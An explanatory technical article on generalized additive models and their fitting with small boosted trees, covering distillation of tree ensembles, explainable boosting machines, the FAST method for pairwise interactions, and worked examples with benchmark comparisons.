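# Distilling tree ensembles into readable additive models

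## Additive models, tree ensembles and distillation

A generalized additive model (GAM) predicts an outcome by adding up one contribution from each feature (a measured input, such as a patient's age or the water content of a concrete mix). Each contribution depends only on its own feature, so a single graph can show it in full. A tree ensemble adds or averages the outputs of many decision trees. Ensembles often predict better than GAMs but are too complex to read. Distillation is the training of one model to reproduce the outputs of another, so an analyst can distill an ensemble into a GAM and then read the GAM. How much the analyst can conclude from the GAM's graphs depends separately on how well the GAM matches the ensemble and how well it matches the facts.

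### Curves that add

In a GAM with n features the prediction satisfies

g(μ) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here μ is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a *shape function*, the curve that gives one feature's contribution at each of its values. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Statisticians usually want the curves smooth, and Wood (2024), in *Generalized Additive Models*, includes smoothness in the definition, but additive models can also use curves made from trees, which go up and down in steps.

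In a set of 1,030 concrete samples, Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, found that compressive strength depends almost linearly on the amount of cement, but that its dependence on water and age is complex and nonlinear. The curves can show these relationships, whereas a linear model would give water and age a single slope each, which would mislead anyone who tried to interpret it.

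Adding 5 to one curve and subtracting 5 from another changes no prediction, so software normally centres every curve to average zero over the data and puts the overall level in β₀. A value of +3 on the water curve then means that water adds three more units of strength than it does on average.

The function g, called the *link*, sets the scale on which the contributions add. For a numerical outcome such as strength, g is usually the identity link, which leaves μ unchanged. For a yes/no outcome, μ is a probability p between 0 and 1, but a sum of curves can be any number. The standard choice of g is therefore the *logit*, the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line.

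Suppose a model of hospital deaths has a constant of −2, and a patient's age contributes +1.5 and blood pressure −0.3. The sum is −0.8, which converts to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.8), or about 31%. Because the contributions are added on the logit scale, a given height on a curve has no fixed value in percentage points. The same +1.5 raises a patient's risk of death from 50% to 82% if everything else adds up to 0, but only from 0.7% to 2.9% if everything else adds up to −5.

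Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, discuss graphs of this kind from a model that predicts death from pneumonia. The age curve, in log odds, is low and steady for patients under 20, climbs quickly after 67, jumps at 86 and drops suddenly past 100. They suspect that the jump and the drop come from how aggressively doctors treat very old patients. A physician can raise such a suspicion only because one graph shows the whole effect of age.

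### What a sum of curves leaves out

Four numbers are enough to show the cost of allowing only one feature per curve. Take two yes/no features, x₁ and x₂, and these outputs:

| | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 0 | 0 | 4 |
| x₂ = 1 | 2 | 10 |

If a sum c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) produced the table, switching x₁ from 0 to 1 would add the same amount, f₁(1) − f₁(0), whatever the value of x₂. But the switch adds 4 in the top row and 8 in the bottom row, so no choice of f₁ and f₂ can reproduce the table. An additive model that gets the first three cells right must predict 4 + 2 = 6 for the last one, an error of 4.

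The shortfall indicates an *interaction*, the part of a joint effect of two or more features that no sum of single-feature effects can reproduce. To capture it, a model needs a *pair term*, f₁₂(x₁, x₂), which can depend on both features. Here, adding a term equal to 4 at (1, 1) and 0 elsewhere lets the model reproduce the table. For two numerical features, the pair term is a surface, which a heat map can display. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) gave the name GA2M to a GAM with a small number of pair terms.

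A term can contain several features without being an interaction. In Lou and colleagues' example, log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃, the first term equals 2 log x₁ + log x₃ for positive values. This is a sum of functions of one feature each, so only the product x₂x₃ needs a pair term.

Adding 2 to every output in the table and then taking logarithms removes the interaction. After the addition, the cells are 2, 6, 4 and 12, so switching x₁ on multiplies the output by 3 and switching x₂ on multiplies it by 2. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions. Whether there is an interaction therefore depends on the link as well as the data, and with the identity link the table has an interaction. For the same reason, the effects in the hospital example add in log odds but not in probabilities.

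### Trees, and too many of them

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes/no tests on their features, such as whether the patient is older than 67, until each case lands in a leaf. A *regression tree* predicts a number, normally the average outcome of the training cases in the leaf. The usual algorithm grows the tree from the top, at each point picking the test that most reduces the variance of the outcomes within the resulting groups. Trees handle interactions automatically. A test on x₁, followed on each side by a test on x₂, gives four leaves that can hold the values 0, 4, 2 and 10 exactly.

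Single trees are unstable. Breiman (2001) found that removing a random 2–3% of his training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. Combining many trees reduces this instability. *Bagging* draws many random samples from the training data, with replacement, grows a tree on each and averages their predictions, so that individual trees' errors tend to cancel. Breiman's *random forests* usually combine bagging with a random choice of a few features to consider at each split, which makes the trees less alike. For classification, the trees can vote instead.

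*Gradient boosting* builds its trees in sequence. The algorithm fits a small tree to the outcomes, computes the residuals (the outcomes minus the predictions so far), fits the next tree to those residuals and adds its predictions to the running sum. It may repeat this for hundreds of rounds. For yes/no outcomes the procedure is similar, but the sum is on a log-odds scale and the residuals are adjusted accordingly.

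How much a forest improves on a single tree varies widely between data sets. Breiman measured test errors of 12.4% for one tree and 3.4% for a forest on a letter-recognition data set, but 25.3% and 24.2% on a diabetes data set. He called working out how 100 trees had arrived at a vote "a Herculean task", and graded forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability, compared with B and A+ for single trees.

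Tree ensembles are hard to understand partly because of their size, but also because their features interact. A hundred trees with 32 leaves each have 3,200 leaves, but any one prediction uses only one leaf from each tree. A reader could therefore trace one patient through 100 short paths, but could not generalise from the result. Age may appear in hundreds of tests, many of them below tests on other features, so the effect of making the patient five years older can depend on all of the patient's other features. Weld and Bansal propose that a model is intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change in a feature will change the output. With a GAM, a reader can do this by looking at the feature's curve, but a typical ensemble has no such curve.

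However, a tree ensemble is a GAM if each tree tests only one feature. The trees for age, for example, add up to a step-shaped curve for age, and the trees for blood pressure add up to another. Lou and colleagues used such trees to build shape functions in 2012.

### Teachers and students

Distillation began as a way to save computation. In 2006 Cristian Bucila, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil introduced *model compression*, which replaces a large model with a small one that behaves in nearly the same way. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2014) describes the procedure, in which the analyst passes unlabelled data through the large model, the *teacher*, records its scores, and trains the small model, the *student*, on those scores. In the 2006 work, small neural networks with a thousandth of the parameters were often as accurate as the ensembles they copied.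 The name *distillation* comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which credits Caruana and his collaborators with showing that a single model could hold the knowledge of an ensemble.

For a teacher F and a student S, training commonly minimises the average of

(F(x) − S(x))²

over the available cases. The true outcome y appears nowhere in this expression. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would therefore make all of the teacher's mistakes too.

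Because the teacher can label any input, the student can learn from cases with no recorded outcome. Ba and Caruana report that compression works best with a very large unlabelled set, and with cases outside the teacher's training set, which the teacher is likely to have overfitted. They also had better results when students learned a network's logits instead of its probabilities. In a yes/no problem, for example, probabilities of 99% and 99.99% are nearly equal, but their logits are 4.6 and 9.2, so a student that must match the logits has to learn the difference. An additive classifier also sums its terms on the logit scale.

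In the mid-1990s, before model compression, Craven and Shavlik trained decision trees as readable students of neural networks in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Additive students came about twenty years later. In *Distill-and-Compare* (2018, first posted in October 2017), Tan, Caruana and colleagues fitted one additive model to the risk scores of a black box (a model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect) and a second to the true outcomes. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018), Tan, Hooker and colleagues wrote that earlier researchers had used trees as distilled students but had not tried additive models.

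Lou and colleagues fitted their 2012 additive models to the true labels, and their 2013 paper likewise defines its loss against the true response y. The additive models in these papers were therefore not distilled from a teacher model, although Caruana co-wrote both papers and their first author, Yin Lou, is also an author of *Distill-and-Compare*. The papers instead used ensembles of small trees to supply the shape functions, and unrestricted ensembles such as random forests, fitted to the same labels, to set the target accuracy for the additive models.

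### Fidelity and accuracy

*Fidelity* is how closely a student's predictions match the teacher's. *Accuracy* is how well a model predicts the true outcomes. A student can have either without the other. Suppose a teacher outputs 0, 4, 2 and 10 in the four cells, and the true values are 0, 4, 2 and 6. A student that reproduces the teacher has perfect fidelity but is wrong by 4 in the last cell. An additive student that outputs 0, 4, 2 and 6 is perfectly accurate, but it misdescribes the teacher because it leaves out the teacher's interaction.

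Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity, the percentage of test cases on which the tree agreed with its network, and accuracy, the percentage that the tree classified correctly. On heart-disease data, fidelity was 94.1% but accuracy was only 81.8%. The tree was wrong on 18.2% of cases and disagreed with the network on 5.9%, so the two made the same mistake on at least 12.3%. On a data set of promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, accuracy was higher than fidelity, at 87.6% against 85.7%.

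In classification, a student's accuracy can differ from its teacher's by no more than the share of cases on which they disagree. The heart-disease network was right on 84.5% of cases and the tree on 81.8%, a gap of 2.7 points, which is well within the 5.9 points allowed by their rate of disagreement. A student with high fidelity is therefore about as accurate as its teacher, whether the teacher is good or poor.

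Tan and colleagues deliberately trained a poor teacher. It was a small neural network, fitted to data from a formula without interactions, and its root mean squared error was 0.46. An additive student of that network also had an error of 0.46 against the true values. The same kind of additive model reached 0.02 when trained on the true labels, so the student's error came from the teacher and not from a lack of capacity. The equal errors do not prove that the student matched the network case by case.

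## Fitting one curve per feature with small trees

Any procedure that learns a function of a single feature can fit an additive model's curves, and the choice of procedure affects both the model's graphs and its accuracy. In 2012, Lou and colleagues compared the established procedures with a new one that builds the curves from small trees. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), part of the InterpretML software package, is the current version of their method.

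### Boosting one feature at a time

The 2012 procedure is gradient boosting in which each tree may test only one feature. The algorithm visits the features in turn:

1. Set every curve to zero.
2. Take the first feature, and compute each training case's residual from the sum of all the curves so far.
3. Draw 100 random samples of the training cases. On each, fit a tree of two to four leaves to the residuals, with this feature as the only input, and average the 100 trees.
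4. Add the average to the feature's curve.
5. Do the same for the next feature, with fresh residuals, and so on to the last. This completes one round, and the algorithm then returns to the first feature.

A two-leaf tree has a threshold, one value for cases below it, and another for cases above it. The 100 samples give slightly different thresholds, so averaging their trees produces a function with small steps, and many rounds can build up a detailed curve.

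With too many rounds, the curves start to fit noise. To choose the number of rounds, Lou and colleagues split the training data into five parts, trained on four, and used the fifth to check when the error stopped improving. They repeated this with each part held out in turn, averaged the five round counts, and retrained on all the training data for that many rounds.

We can follow a whole round on the four-cell table with outputs 0, 4, 2 and 10, assuming that each cell holds the same number of cases and leaving out the bagging. We start from the mean outcome, 4. The table below gives the residuals after each step, with the cells written as (x₁, x₂).

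| | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | Mean squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After subtracting the mean | −4 | 0 | −2 | 6 | 14 |
| After fitting x₁ | −1 | −3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| After fitting x₂ | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the cells with x₁ = 0 average −3 and those with x₁ = 1 average +3, so these averages become the values of the first curve. Subtracting them gives the second row, where the cells with x₂ = 0 average −2 and those with x₂ = 1 average +2. These are the values of the second curve. A further round would change nothing, because the last row averages zero at each value of each feature.

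The model now predicts −1, 5, 3 and 9, missing every cell by 1, for a mean squared error of 1. An additive model that gets three cells right and misses the fourth by 4 has a mean squared error of 4, so an algorithm that minimises squared error spreads the error across all four cells. The remaining pattern of +1 and −1 is the interaction. The first curve's rise of 6 when x₁ switches on is an average, since in the data the switch adds either 4 or 8.

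For a yes/no outcome, with labels y of +1 and −1, the running sum F is half the log odds, so subtracting it from the label would make no sense. The algorithm instead fits its trees to

ỹ = 2y / (1 + e^(2yF))

ỹ is close to zero when the model is confidently right and close to 2 or −2 when it is confidently wrong. At F = 2, a case labelled +1 has a ỹ of 0.04 and a case labelled −1 has a ỹ of −1.96. Each leaf then predicts the sum of its ỹ values divided by the sum of |ỹ|(2 − |ỹ|). For a leaf with three deaths and one survivor, all at F = 0, the result is 2/4 = 0.5. Adding 0.5 to F raises the predicted risk from 50% to 73%, close to the leaf's actual death rate of 75%.

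### Penalised splines and backfitting

Statisticians had usually fitted additive models with *splines*, curves that join several polynomial pieces smoothly. A spline is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, so fitting it means finding the weights. Penalised least squares finds the weights for all the features together, by minimising

Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ fⱼ(xᵢⱼ))² + λ Σⱼ ∫ fⱼ″(x)² dx

The first term is the squared error over the training cases. The second penalises wiggliness, since the second derivative f″ is large wherever a curve bends sharply. A large λ forces every curve towards a straight line, and a small one lets the curves follow the data closely. Lou and colleagues used the R package mgcv, which sets λ automatically. The penalty for a sudden jump is very large, so a penalised spline tends to replace it with a ramp.

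*Backfitting* is an older loop that works with either splines or trees. Like boosting, it goes through the features one at a time, but at each visit it replaces the feature's curve with a new one fitted to whatever the other curves leave unexplained. In the four-cell example, it gives the same curves as boosting. In larger problems, backfitting needs larger trees than boosting because each new fit has to capture the entire curve, while boosting only adds a small correction at each visit.

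In the regression tests, boosting did slightly better than backfitting, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the classification tests, some backfitting runs diverged or never finished. Backfitting was also the slowest method, since it discards its earlier work in every round.

### The 2012 comparison

Lou and colleagues tested these methods on 12 data sets, six for regression and six for classification, each with 1,030 to 50,000 cases and up to 90 features. One regression set was synthetic, and they left it out of the averages. They measured error by 5-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set for a model trained on the rest. To average across data sets, they divided each method's error by the error of penalised splines on the same data, so a score below 1.00 means a lower error than splines.

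Their recommended version uses validation data to choose the number of leaves for each data set, usually two, three or four. The table below compares this adaptive version with the alternatives. The first two rows are normalised averages. The other rows are raw errors, given as root mean squared error for Concrete and Music and as the percentage of wrong classifications for the rest.

| | Linear or logistic regression | Splines | Adaptive bagged trees | Random forest |
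|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression average | 1.68 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Classification average | 1.22 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Concrete | 10.43 | 5.67 | 4.89 | 4.98 |
| Music | 9.61 | 9.27 | 9.42 | 9.70 |
| Spambase | 7.67 | 6.43 | 4.78 | 4.48 |
| Adult | 16.04 | 15.00 | 14.58 | 14.85 |
| Letter | 27.54 | 17.47 | 17.21 | 6.23 |

On the regression problems, replacing straight lines with curves achieved, on average, most of the improvement that a forest achieves, but the results differed greatly between data sets. On Concrete the additive model matched the forest, as the gap between 4.89 and 4.98 is much smaller than the variation between folds, which was about 0.4. But Additive Groves, another unrestricted tree ensemble, reached 4.25 on the same data, which suggests that the ingredients of concrete do have joint effects and that the forest modeled them poorly.

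On Letter, the additive model was wrong almost three times as often as the forest. The task was to classify a printed letter, from its measurements, as belonging to the first half of the alphabet (A to M) or the second. The letters in each half have no common shape, so a single measurement is probably of little use except in combination with others. Tree-built curves hardly improved on splines here because the errors came from the additive form. Letter also accounts for much of the forest's lead in the classification average. Without it, the averages would be about 0.93 for the additive model and 0.89 for the forest.

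Trees' lead over splines depends to a similar degree on a single data set, the email collection Spambase, where trees cut the error by a quarter. Without it, their classification average would be about 0.98. On Music, splines did better than trees, and the forest did worse than a linear model. The evidence therefore supports tree-built curves as a good default, though their advantage over splines is usually small and only occasionally large.

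The synthetic data came from a sum of six one-feature functions, such as a square root and a sine, plus noise. The error was 0.03 for the adaptive trees, 0.04 for splines and 0.55 for the forest. When the true function is additive, a model that can fit interactions can do far worse than one that can't.

### Why the trees are small and bagged

To explain these results, Lou and colleagues split the error of each method on the regression sets into parts:

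expected loss = bias² + variance + noise

They set aside 20% of the cases for testing and trained each method on ten random samples of the rest. Variance is how much the ten models' predictions for a case scatter around their average, and bias is how far that average is from the truth. They estimated bias using the recorded outcomes, so the estimate includes the noise in those outcomes, but this noise is the same for every method and does not affect the comparison.

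Splines had very low variance but sometimes a higher bias. The wiggliness penalty keeps the curve nearly the same from sample to sample, but it also makes the curve miss the same sharp bends every time. This is underfitting, and more data will not necessarily fix it if the curve remains too stiff.

Large trees have the opposite problem. A tree with 16 leaves splits a feature's range into 16 intervals, and the average residual in an interval with few cases depends heavily on which cases were sampled. Boosting then adds many such trees together. Without bagging, the normalised regression error rose from 0.98 with two leaves to 1.36 with 16. Tree size mattered much less in the classification tests, where averages stayed between 0.95 and 0.98 for all sizes from two to 16 leaves.

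Bagging reduces variance of this kind and leaves the bias almost unchanged. Inside boosting, it also means that each step leaves cleaner residuals for the next. With bagging, the regression error was 0.96 for trees with two leaves and 1.09 for trees with 16, so large trees were much less harmful than without bagging but still worse than small ones. Lou and colleagues did not expect bagging to help splines, whose variance was already low.

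Konstantinov and Utkin (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning with an Ensemble of Gradient Boosting Machines*, got a similar result with a different design. They boost a separate model for each feature in parallel, using trees that split once at a random point. To their surprise, these trees gave better results than deep ones.

### Smooth curves and jagged ones

Curves from trees look rougher than splines, and a reader may well find the splines easier to interpret. Lou and colleagues defend the roughness by arguing that many real effects are abrupt. Water freezes and boils at particular temperatures, a flowing fluid becomes unstable quite suddenly as its speed rises, and people often use cut-offs when they decide on loans, school admissions or medical treatment. On the concrete data, the tree and spline curves for coarse and fine aggregate differed even in slope in some places. On Spambase,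 some spline curves rose or fell steeply at the right-hand end, where there were few emails and the confidence intervals were very wide.

In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) fitted several kinds of additive model to data on deaths in intensive care. One feature was the PFratio, a measure of how well a patient converts oxygen in the air to oxygen in the blood. The EBM's curve showed a sharp drop in risk at 332. Staff usually do not measure the ratio in healthier patients, and the people who prepared the data had filled in the missing values with the population mean, 332. The drop is a real feature of the data, but it comes from how they were recorded and prepared, not from the patients' breathing. The spline could not represent the drop, so its curve was distorted between 300 and 600 and underestimated the risk of patients in that range.

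In the same data, the tree-built curves for blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think medical intervention is the likely cause, since doctors may treat patients more actively once a reading passes a round number. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025), Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues used simulations, hospital data and studies over time to show that such thresholds can produce sudden jumps in mortality risk and even make a worse reading appear safer than a better one. Caruana is an author of all these papers and helped develop the tree method, but anyone can check the explanation of the drop at 332 against how the data were prepared.

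An analyst who knows that an effect must be smooth has good reason to use splines instead of trees. In a simulation in *Random Planted Forest* (2020), which introduces another tree ensemble that people can read directly, only two of 30 features mattered and both effects were sine waves. With 500 cases, the spline model clearly performed best of the three methods. When the curves had a jump instead, only the tree method captured their shape satisfactorily.

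Without such knowledge, a jump in a tree-built curve is ambiguous. *GAMI-Net* (2020) argues that EBMs sometimes produce unexpected jumps that are hard to explain, and that outliers and noise can make this worse. Test accuracy often cannot resolve the ambiguity. Using records of reoffending from Broward County, Florida, Chang and colleagues found two models with similar accuracy but different curves for the length of a defendant's stay. Risk rose strongly with length of stay in the spline model, but length of stay had no effect in the other model, which penalises differences between neighbouring values and so favours flat curves.

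Another option is to fit with trees and smooth the curves afterwards. One model in *Agentic-imodels* (2026) runs 200 rounds of boosting with two-leaf trees, then passes over each curve three times, replacing every value with 60% of itself plus 20% of each neighbour. This brings more of the curves close enough to straight lines for the software to display them as simple slopes. But the smoothing blurs real thresholds as well as noise. Three passes over a clean jump from 0 to 10 turn the values around it into about 0.1, 0.8, 3.2, 6.8, 9.2 and 9.9, so the largest step falls from 10 to 3.6.

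Error bars can help a reader to decide whether a jump is noise. The usual method is the bootstrap, which refits the model on many random resamples of the data and measures how much the curves vary. This takes a lot of computation, and Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, note that it has only a heuristic justification. They propose averaging the trees instead of summing them. In round b, a feature's curve becomes

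f_b = ((b − 1)/b) f_(b−1) + (λ/b) t_b

where t_b is the new tree and λ is the learning rate. As the rounds continue, the curves settle on a known statistical estimator, up to a scale factor that the method corrects. In large samples its errors follow a normal distribution, so the software can calculate a confidence band for each curve without refitting. The mean squared error falls in proportion to n^(−2/3), where n is the number of cases, so eight times as much data cuts it to a quarter. Standard EBMs have no such guarantee. However, the proof assumes that the true function is additive and that the slope of each curve is bounded. A true jump breaks the second assumption, so the guarantee does not cover the very cases in which readers most need to know whether a jump is real.

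### What the EBM software does now

An EBM still fits small trees to residuals one feature at a time, but almost every detail has changed since 2012. The table lists the defaults from InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* as of 2026.

| | 2012 procedure | EBM defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Feature values | No binning | Up to 1,024 bins per feature |
| Leaves per tree | Usually 2 to 4, chosen on validation data | 2 |
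| Share of each tree added to the curve | All of it | 1.5% (classification), 4% (regression) |
| Bagging | 100 trees within each step | 14 complete models, none within steps |
| Stopping | Average count from five validation runs | After 100 rounds without improvement |

*Binning* sorts the values of a feature into intervals before training, by default with about equally many cases in each. The trees can split only at the boundaries between bins, which saves time and makes the finished curve a list with one number per bin. According to InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the software makes a prediction by looking up one number for each feature and adding them. The curves are still step functions, as *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) points out, though with hundreds of bins the steps can be too small to notice.

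The low learning rate makes the order of the features almost irrelevant. Suppose a data set contains the same feature twice, with a true effect of −3 or +3. If the algorithm added every tree in full, the first copy would take the entire effect and the second would have a flat curve. At a rate of 4%, the first copy removes 4% of the residual, the second removes 4% of what remains, and so on. After many rounds, their curves reach about ±1.53 and ±1.47, so a reader would see that the two features share the effect, whichever came first.

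Bagging now happens outside the boosting steps instead of inside them. The software trains 14 complete models, each with a different 15% of the data held back to decide when to stop, and averages their curves. The spread of the 14 curves also gives the error bars on the graphs. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, letting each model overfit slightly can help, because averaging reduces the extra variance while the lower bias remains. Users can still turn on bagging within the steps. InterpretML recommends 20 inner samples or none, and warns that 20 typically makes training 20 times slower.

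Since February 2024, the software has also smoothed its curves by default. For the first 75 rounds in classification, or 500 in regression, it splits each feature at random points instead of the best ones. According to InterpretML's *Smoothing EBMs*, this creates a smooth baseline, and ordinary splitting can then fit any sharp transitions. In a demonstration on 50,000 synthetic cases, an EBM recovered both smooth and square waves. But it used 5,000 smoothing rounds and an extra penalty, so the demonstration does not show how well the defaults would do.

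The same release changed the order in which the software visits the features. By default, it now takes ten *greedy* steps, each on whichever feature reduces the error most, for every cyclic step, although InterpretML's general description still says that the algorithm cycles through the features. Another default setting stops the cyclic steps from changing the curves, so they only update the estimates of how useful each feature is. After the smoothing rounds, greedy steps therefore appear to make nearly all the changes to the curves.

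Greedy selection can change what the graphs show. Chang and colleagues compared the cycling EBM of 2020 with a purely greedy version. On the reoffending data, the greedy model showed little or no effect of race, while the cycling model showed a much larger one. The greedy model's overall loss was only 0.5% higher, so other features that correlate with race probably supplied the information about race. Its loss was 6.5% higher for the 31 Asian defendants and 2.3% lower for the 11 Native American defendants, but differences for such small groups are weak evidence. The difference between the graphs matters more, because someone checking the greedy model for racial bias could have found none. Chang and colleagues did not test today's combination of random splits, low learning rates and greedy steps, so it is unclear how far their warning applies to it. Users who want the older behaviour can set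 the greedy ratio to zero.

The defaults continue to change. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret* dates the 14 outer models and the two-leaf trees for classification to March 2025, and the current limit of 50,000 rounds to June 2025. Two analysts using different versions of the software may therefore get different curves from the same data, so a published graph should include the software version and settings.

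### Curves from neural networks

*Additive Models Explained* (2025) treats splines, boosted trees and neural networks as the common ways to build the curves. A *neural additive model*, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced, gives each feature a small neural network and adds up their outputs. Training adjusts all the networks together instead of cycling through the features. The curves are continuous. According to *GAMI-Net*, which also builds its curves this way, they consist of straight segments or smooth bends depending on the type of unit in the network. Konstantinov and Utkin point out that it is difficult to choose the size of the networks, because large ones can overfit when data are scarce and small ones may be unable to produce the shape that a feature needs.

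## Choosing and fitting pairs of features

The boosted curves in the four-cell example miss every cell by 1, and more rounds of boosting cannot improve them. A GA2M can remove the remaining error with a pair term, and two features form only one pair. But n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 for 20 features, 4,950 for 100 and about 12.5 million for 5,000. Fitting a surface to every pair would be slow and risk overfitting, and nobody could look through all the heat maps.

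In 2013, Lou and colleagues published FAST, a quick way to rank all pairs of features, and a method for fitting the top-ranked pairs. FAST is still the standard choice in the EBM software. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) used EBMs with pairs selected with FAST.

### Two stages

The most thorough approach would add one pair at a time. At each step, the algorithm would fit the best model it could with the pairs chosen so far, compute the residuals, fit a surface to them for each remaining pair, and add the pair whose surface reduced the error most. It would then refit the whole model and repeat until accuracy stopped improving. Lou and colleagues describe this procedure but consider it too expensive for large data sets. Their practical version has two stages:

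1. Fit the single-feature curves by boosting, as in a GAM without pairs, until they stop improving.
2. Freeze the curves. Rank all the pairs on the residuals, keep the top K, and fit pair terms for those K to the residuals, again by boosting.

The analyst sets K according to the available computing power.

In the four-cell example, the first stage leaves residuals of +1 at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and −1 in the other two cells. An ordinary regression tree has trouble with this pattern because it chooses its first test by how much that test alone reduces the error. A test on either x₁ or x₂ leaves one +1 and one −1 on each side, so both sides average zero and the error does not fall. The same thing happens in larger problems, because the first stage ends when no further cut on a single feature helps. An ordinary tree would then choose its first test more or less at random.

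Lou and colleagues therefore search for three cuts together. One cut divides the range of the first feature, and each side gets its own cut on the second feature. The algorithm tries every position for the first cut, repeats the search with the two features' roles swapped, and keeps the better result. In the example, this gives a pair term of +1 or −1 that matches the residuals exactly. It raises the model's prediction at (1, 1) from 9 to 10 and lowers the prediction at (1, 0) from 5 to 4, so both are correct.

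### How FAST ranks a pair

FAST ranks the pairs using an even simpler surface. It places one cut on each feature, which divides the cases into four quadrants, and predicts the mean residual in each. A pair's score is the reduction in squared error from its best combination of cuts.

FAST first sorts each feature into b bins with about equally many cases. For each pair, it then takes these steps:

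1. Go through the N cases once, and record the number of cases and the sum of their residuals in each of the b × b cells.
2. Add up the cells cumulatively. This gives, for every combination of cuts, the totals for the quadrant in which both features are low.
3. Find the totals for the other three quadrants by subtraction.
4. Compute the squared error for every combination of cuts, and keep the lowest.

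The subtraction uses cumulative totals already available for each single feature, so FAST does not need another pass over the data. Suppose the residuals sum to 0 overall, 12 below the cut on the first feature, 5 below the cut on the second, and 20 below both cuts. Then they sum to 12 − 20 = −8 for the cases below only the first cut, 5 − 20 = −15 for those below only the second, and 0 − (20 − 8 − 15) = 3 for the rest.

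The error is just as quick to compute. If quadrant q has w_q cases whose residuals e sum to t_q, the quadrant's prediction is t_q / w_q, and the squared error that remains is

Σᵢ eᵢ² − Σ_q t_q² / w_q

The first sum is the same for every pair, so only the second affects the ranking. In the four-cell example with one case per cell, each quadrant holds a single residual of +1 or −1. The squared residuals sum to 4 and the second sum is also 4, so the error falls from 4 to 0.

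Scoring a pair takes time proportional to N + b², for N data points and b bins per feature. Lou and colleagues used 8 bins for ranking, which allows only 49 combinations of cuts, so nearly all the time goes into the pass through the data. They used up to 256 bins per feature to fit the final pair terms.

### Results on ten data sets

Lou and colleagues compared GA2Ms with GAMs and random forests on five regression and five classification problems. They trained on 80% of each data set and tested on the rest. In the table below, the averages are relative to the GAM's error on the same data. The other rows give the root mean squared error for Pole and CalHousing and the percentage of cases misclassified for the other data sets.

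| | GAM | GA2M | Random forest | Pairs in the GA2M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression average | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | |
| Classification average | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.79 | |
| Pole | 21.62 | 10.59 | 11.38 | 1,000 |
| CalHousing | 5.76 | 5.00 | 4.90 | All |
| Letter | 17.84 | 8.62 | 6.16 | All |
| Magic | 14.85 | 13.88 | 12.45 | All |
| Gisette | 3.95 | 2.91 | 3.25 | 1,000 |
| Physics | 28.83 | 28.20 | 28.48 | 1,000 |

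On average, the pairs brought the additive model almost level with the forest. Much of the improvement came from two data sets, Pole (a telecommunications problem) and Letter, where the pairs cut the error by about half. Without Pole, the regression averages would be about 0.93 for the GA2M and 0.91 for the forest. Without Letter, both classification averages would be about 0.90.

On Letter, the GA2M closed about four-fifths of the gap between the GAM and the forest but still made 40% more errors than the forest. Telling letters apart probably depends on combinations of three or more measurements, which pair terms cannot represent. On Pole, Gisette and Physics, the GA2M had lower error than the forest, though the differences were smaller than the forest's variation between runs. Lou and colleagues suggest that, when data are limited, restricting a model to pairs can reduce error from variance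 by more than it increases error from bias.

On the five data sets with the most features, they also tried adding random pairs. On Pole, random pairs reduced the error to 11.37, which was most of the improvement that FAST achieved. But Pole has fewer than 1,200 possible pairs, so any list of 1,000 contains most of the useful ones. Physics is a better test of the ranking. Random pairs left its error at 28.82%, practically the same as with no pairs, while the pairs from FAST reduced it to 28.20%.

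### Reading a thousand heat maps

Lou and colleagues call GA2Ms intelligible because a person can view each term as a curve or a heat map, but their accuracy figures come from models with many terms. Five of the ten models contained 1,000 pairs. The other five contained every possible pair, which meant 120 heat maps for the 16 measurements in Letter. Viewing 1,000 heat maps for one minute each would take almost 17 hours. The 2013 results therefore show that pair terms are enough for high accuracy on many problems, but not how accurate a GA2M is when it is small enough to read.

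Lou and colleagues propose ranking the terms by their standard deviation over the data and reading the strongest. For a model that ranks search results, they display the ten strongest curves and the ten strongest heat maps. These plots are a useful summary, but the remaining 990 pairs still affect every prediction. If those pairs varied independently, each with one-thirtieth of the strongest term's standard deviation, their sum would vary about as much as that term.

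The current EBM software includes far fewer pairs, by default three per feature for classification and five for regression, according to InterpretML. A regression model with 20 features therefore has 20 curves and 100 heat maps. More pairs usually improve accuracy, and regression models do best with 25 to 50 pairs per feature. With 100 features, that is at least half of all possible pairs. InterpretML says this would usually be too many for interpretability, and suggests detecting more pairs than needed and then dropping the less important ones. InterpretML's *Custom Interactions* shows that users can also supply their own list of pairs or triples.

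Even a single heat map can be hard to read. By default, an EBM divides each feature in a pair into as many as 64 bins, so one heat map can have 4,096 cells. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the resulting contours are often too irregular to interpret or check against knowledge of the subject. His alternative limits each pair term to one smooth hill or valley with elliptical contours, though its sides may differ in steepness. Each term starts as a weighted mixture of all the features, and training gradually narrows it to two, so the pairs don't have to be ranked separately.

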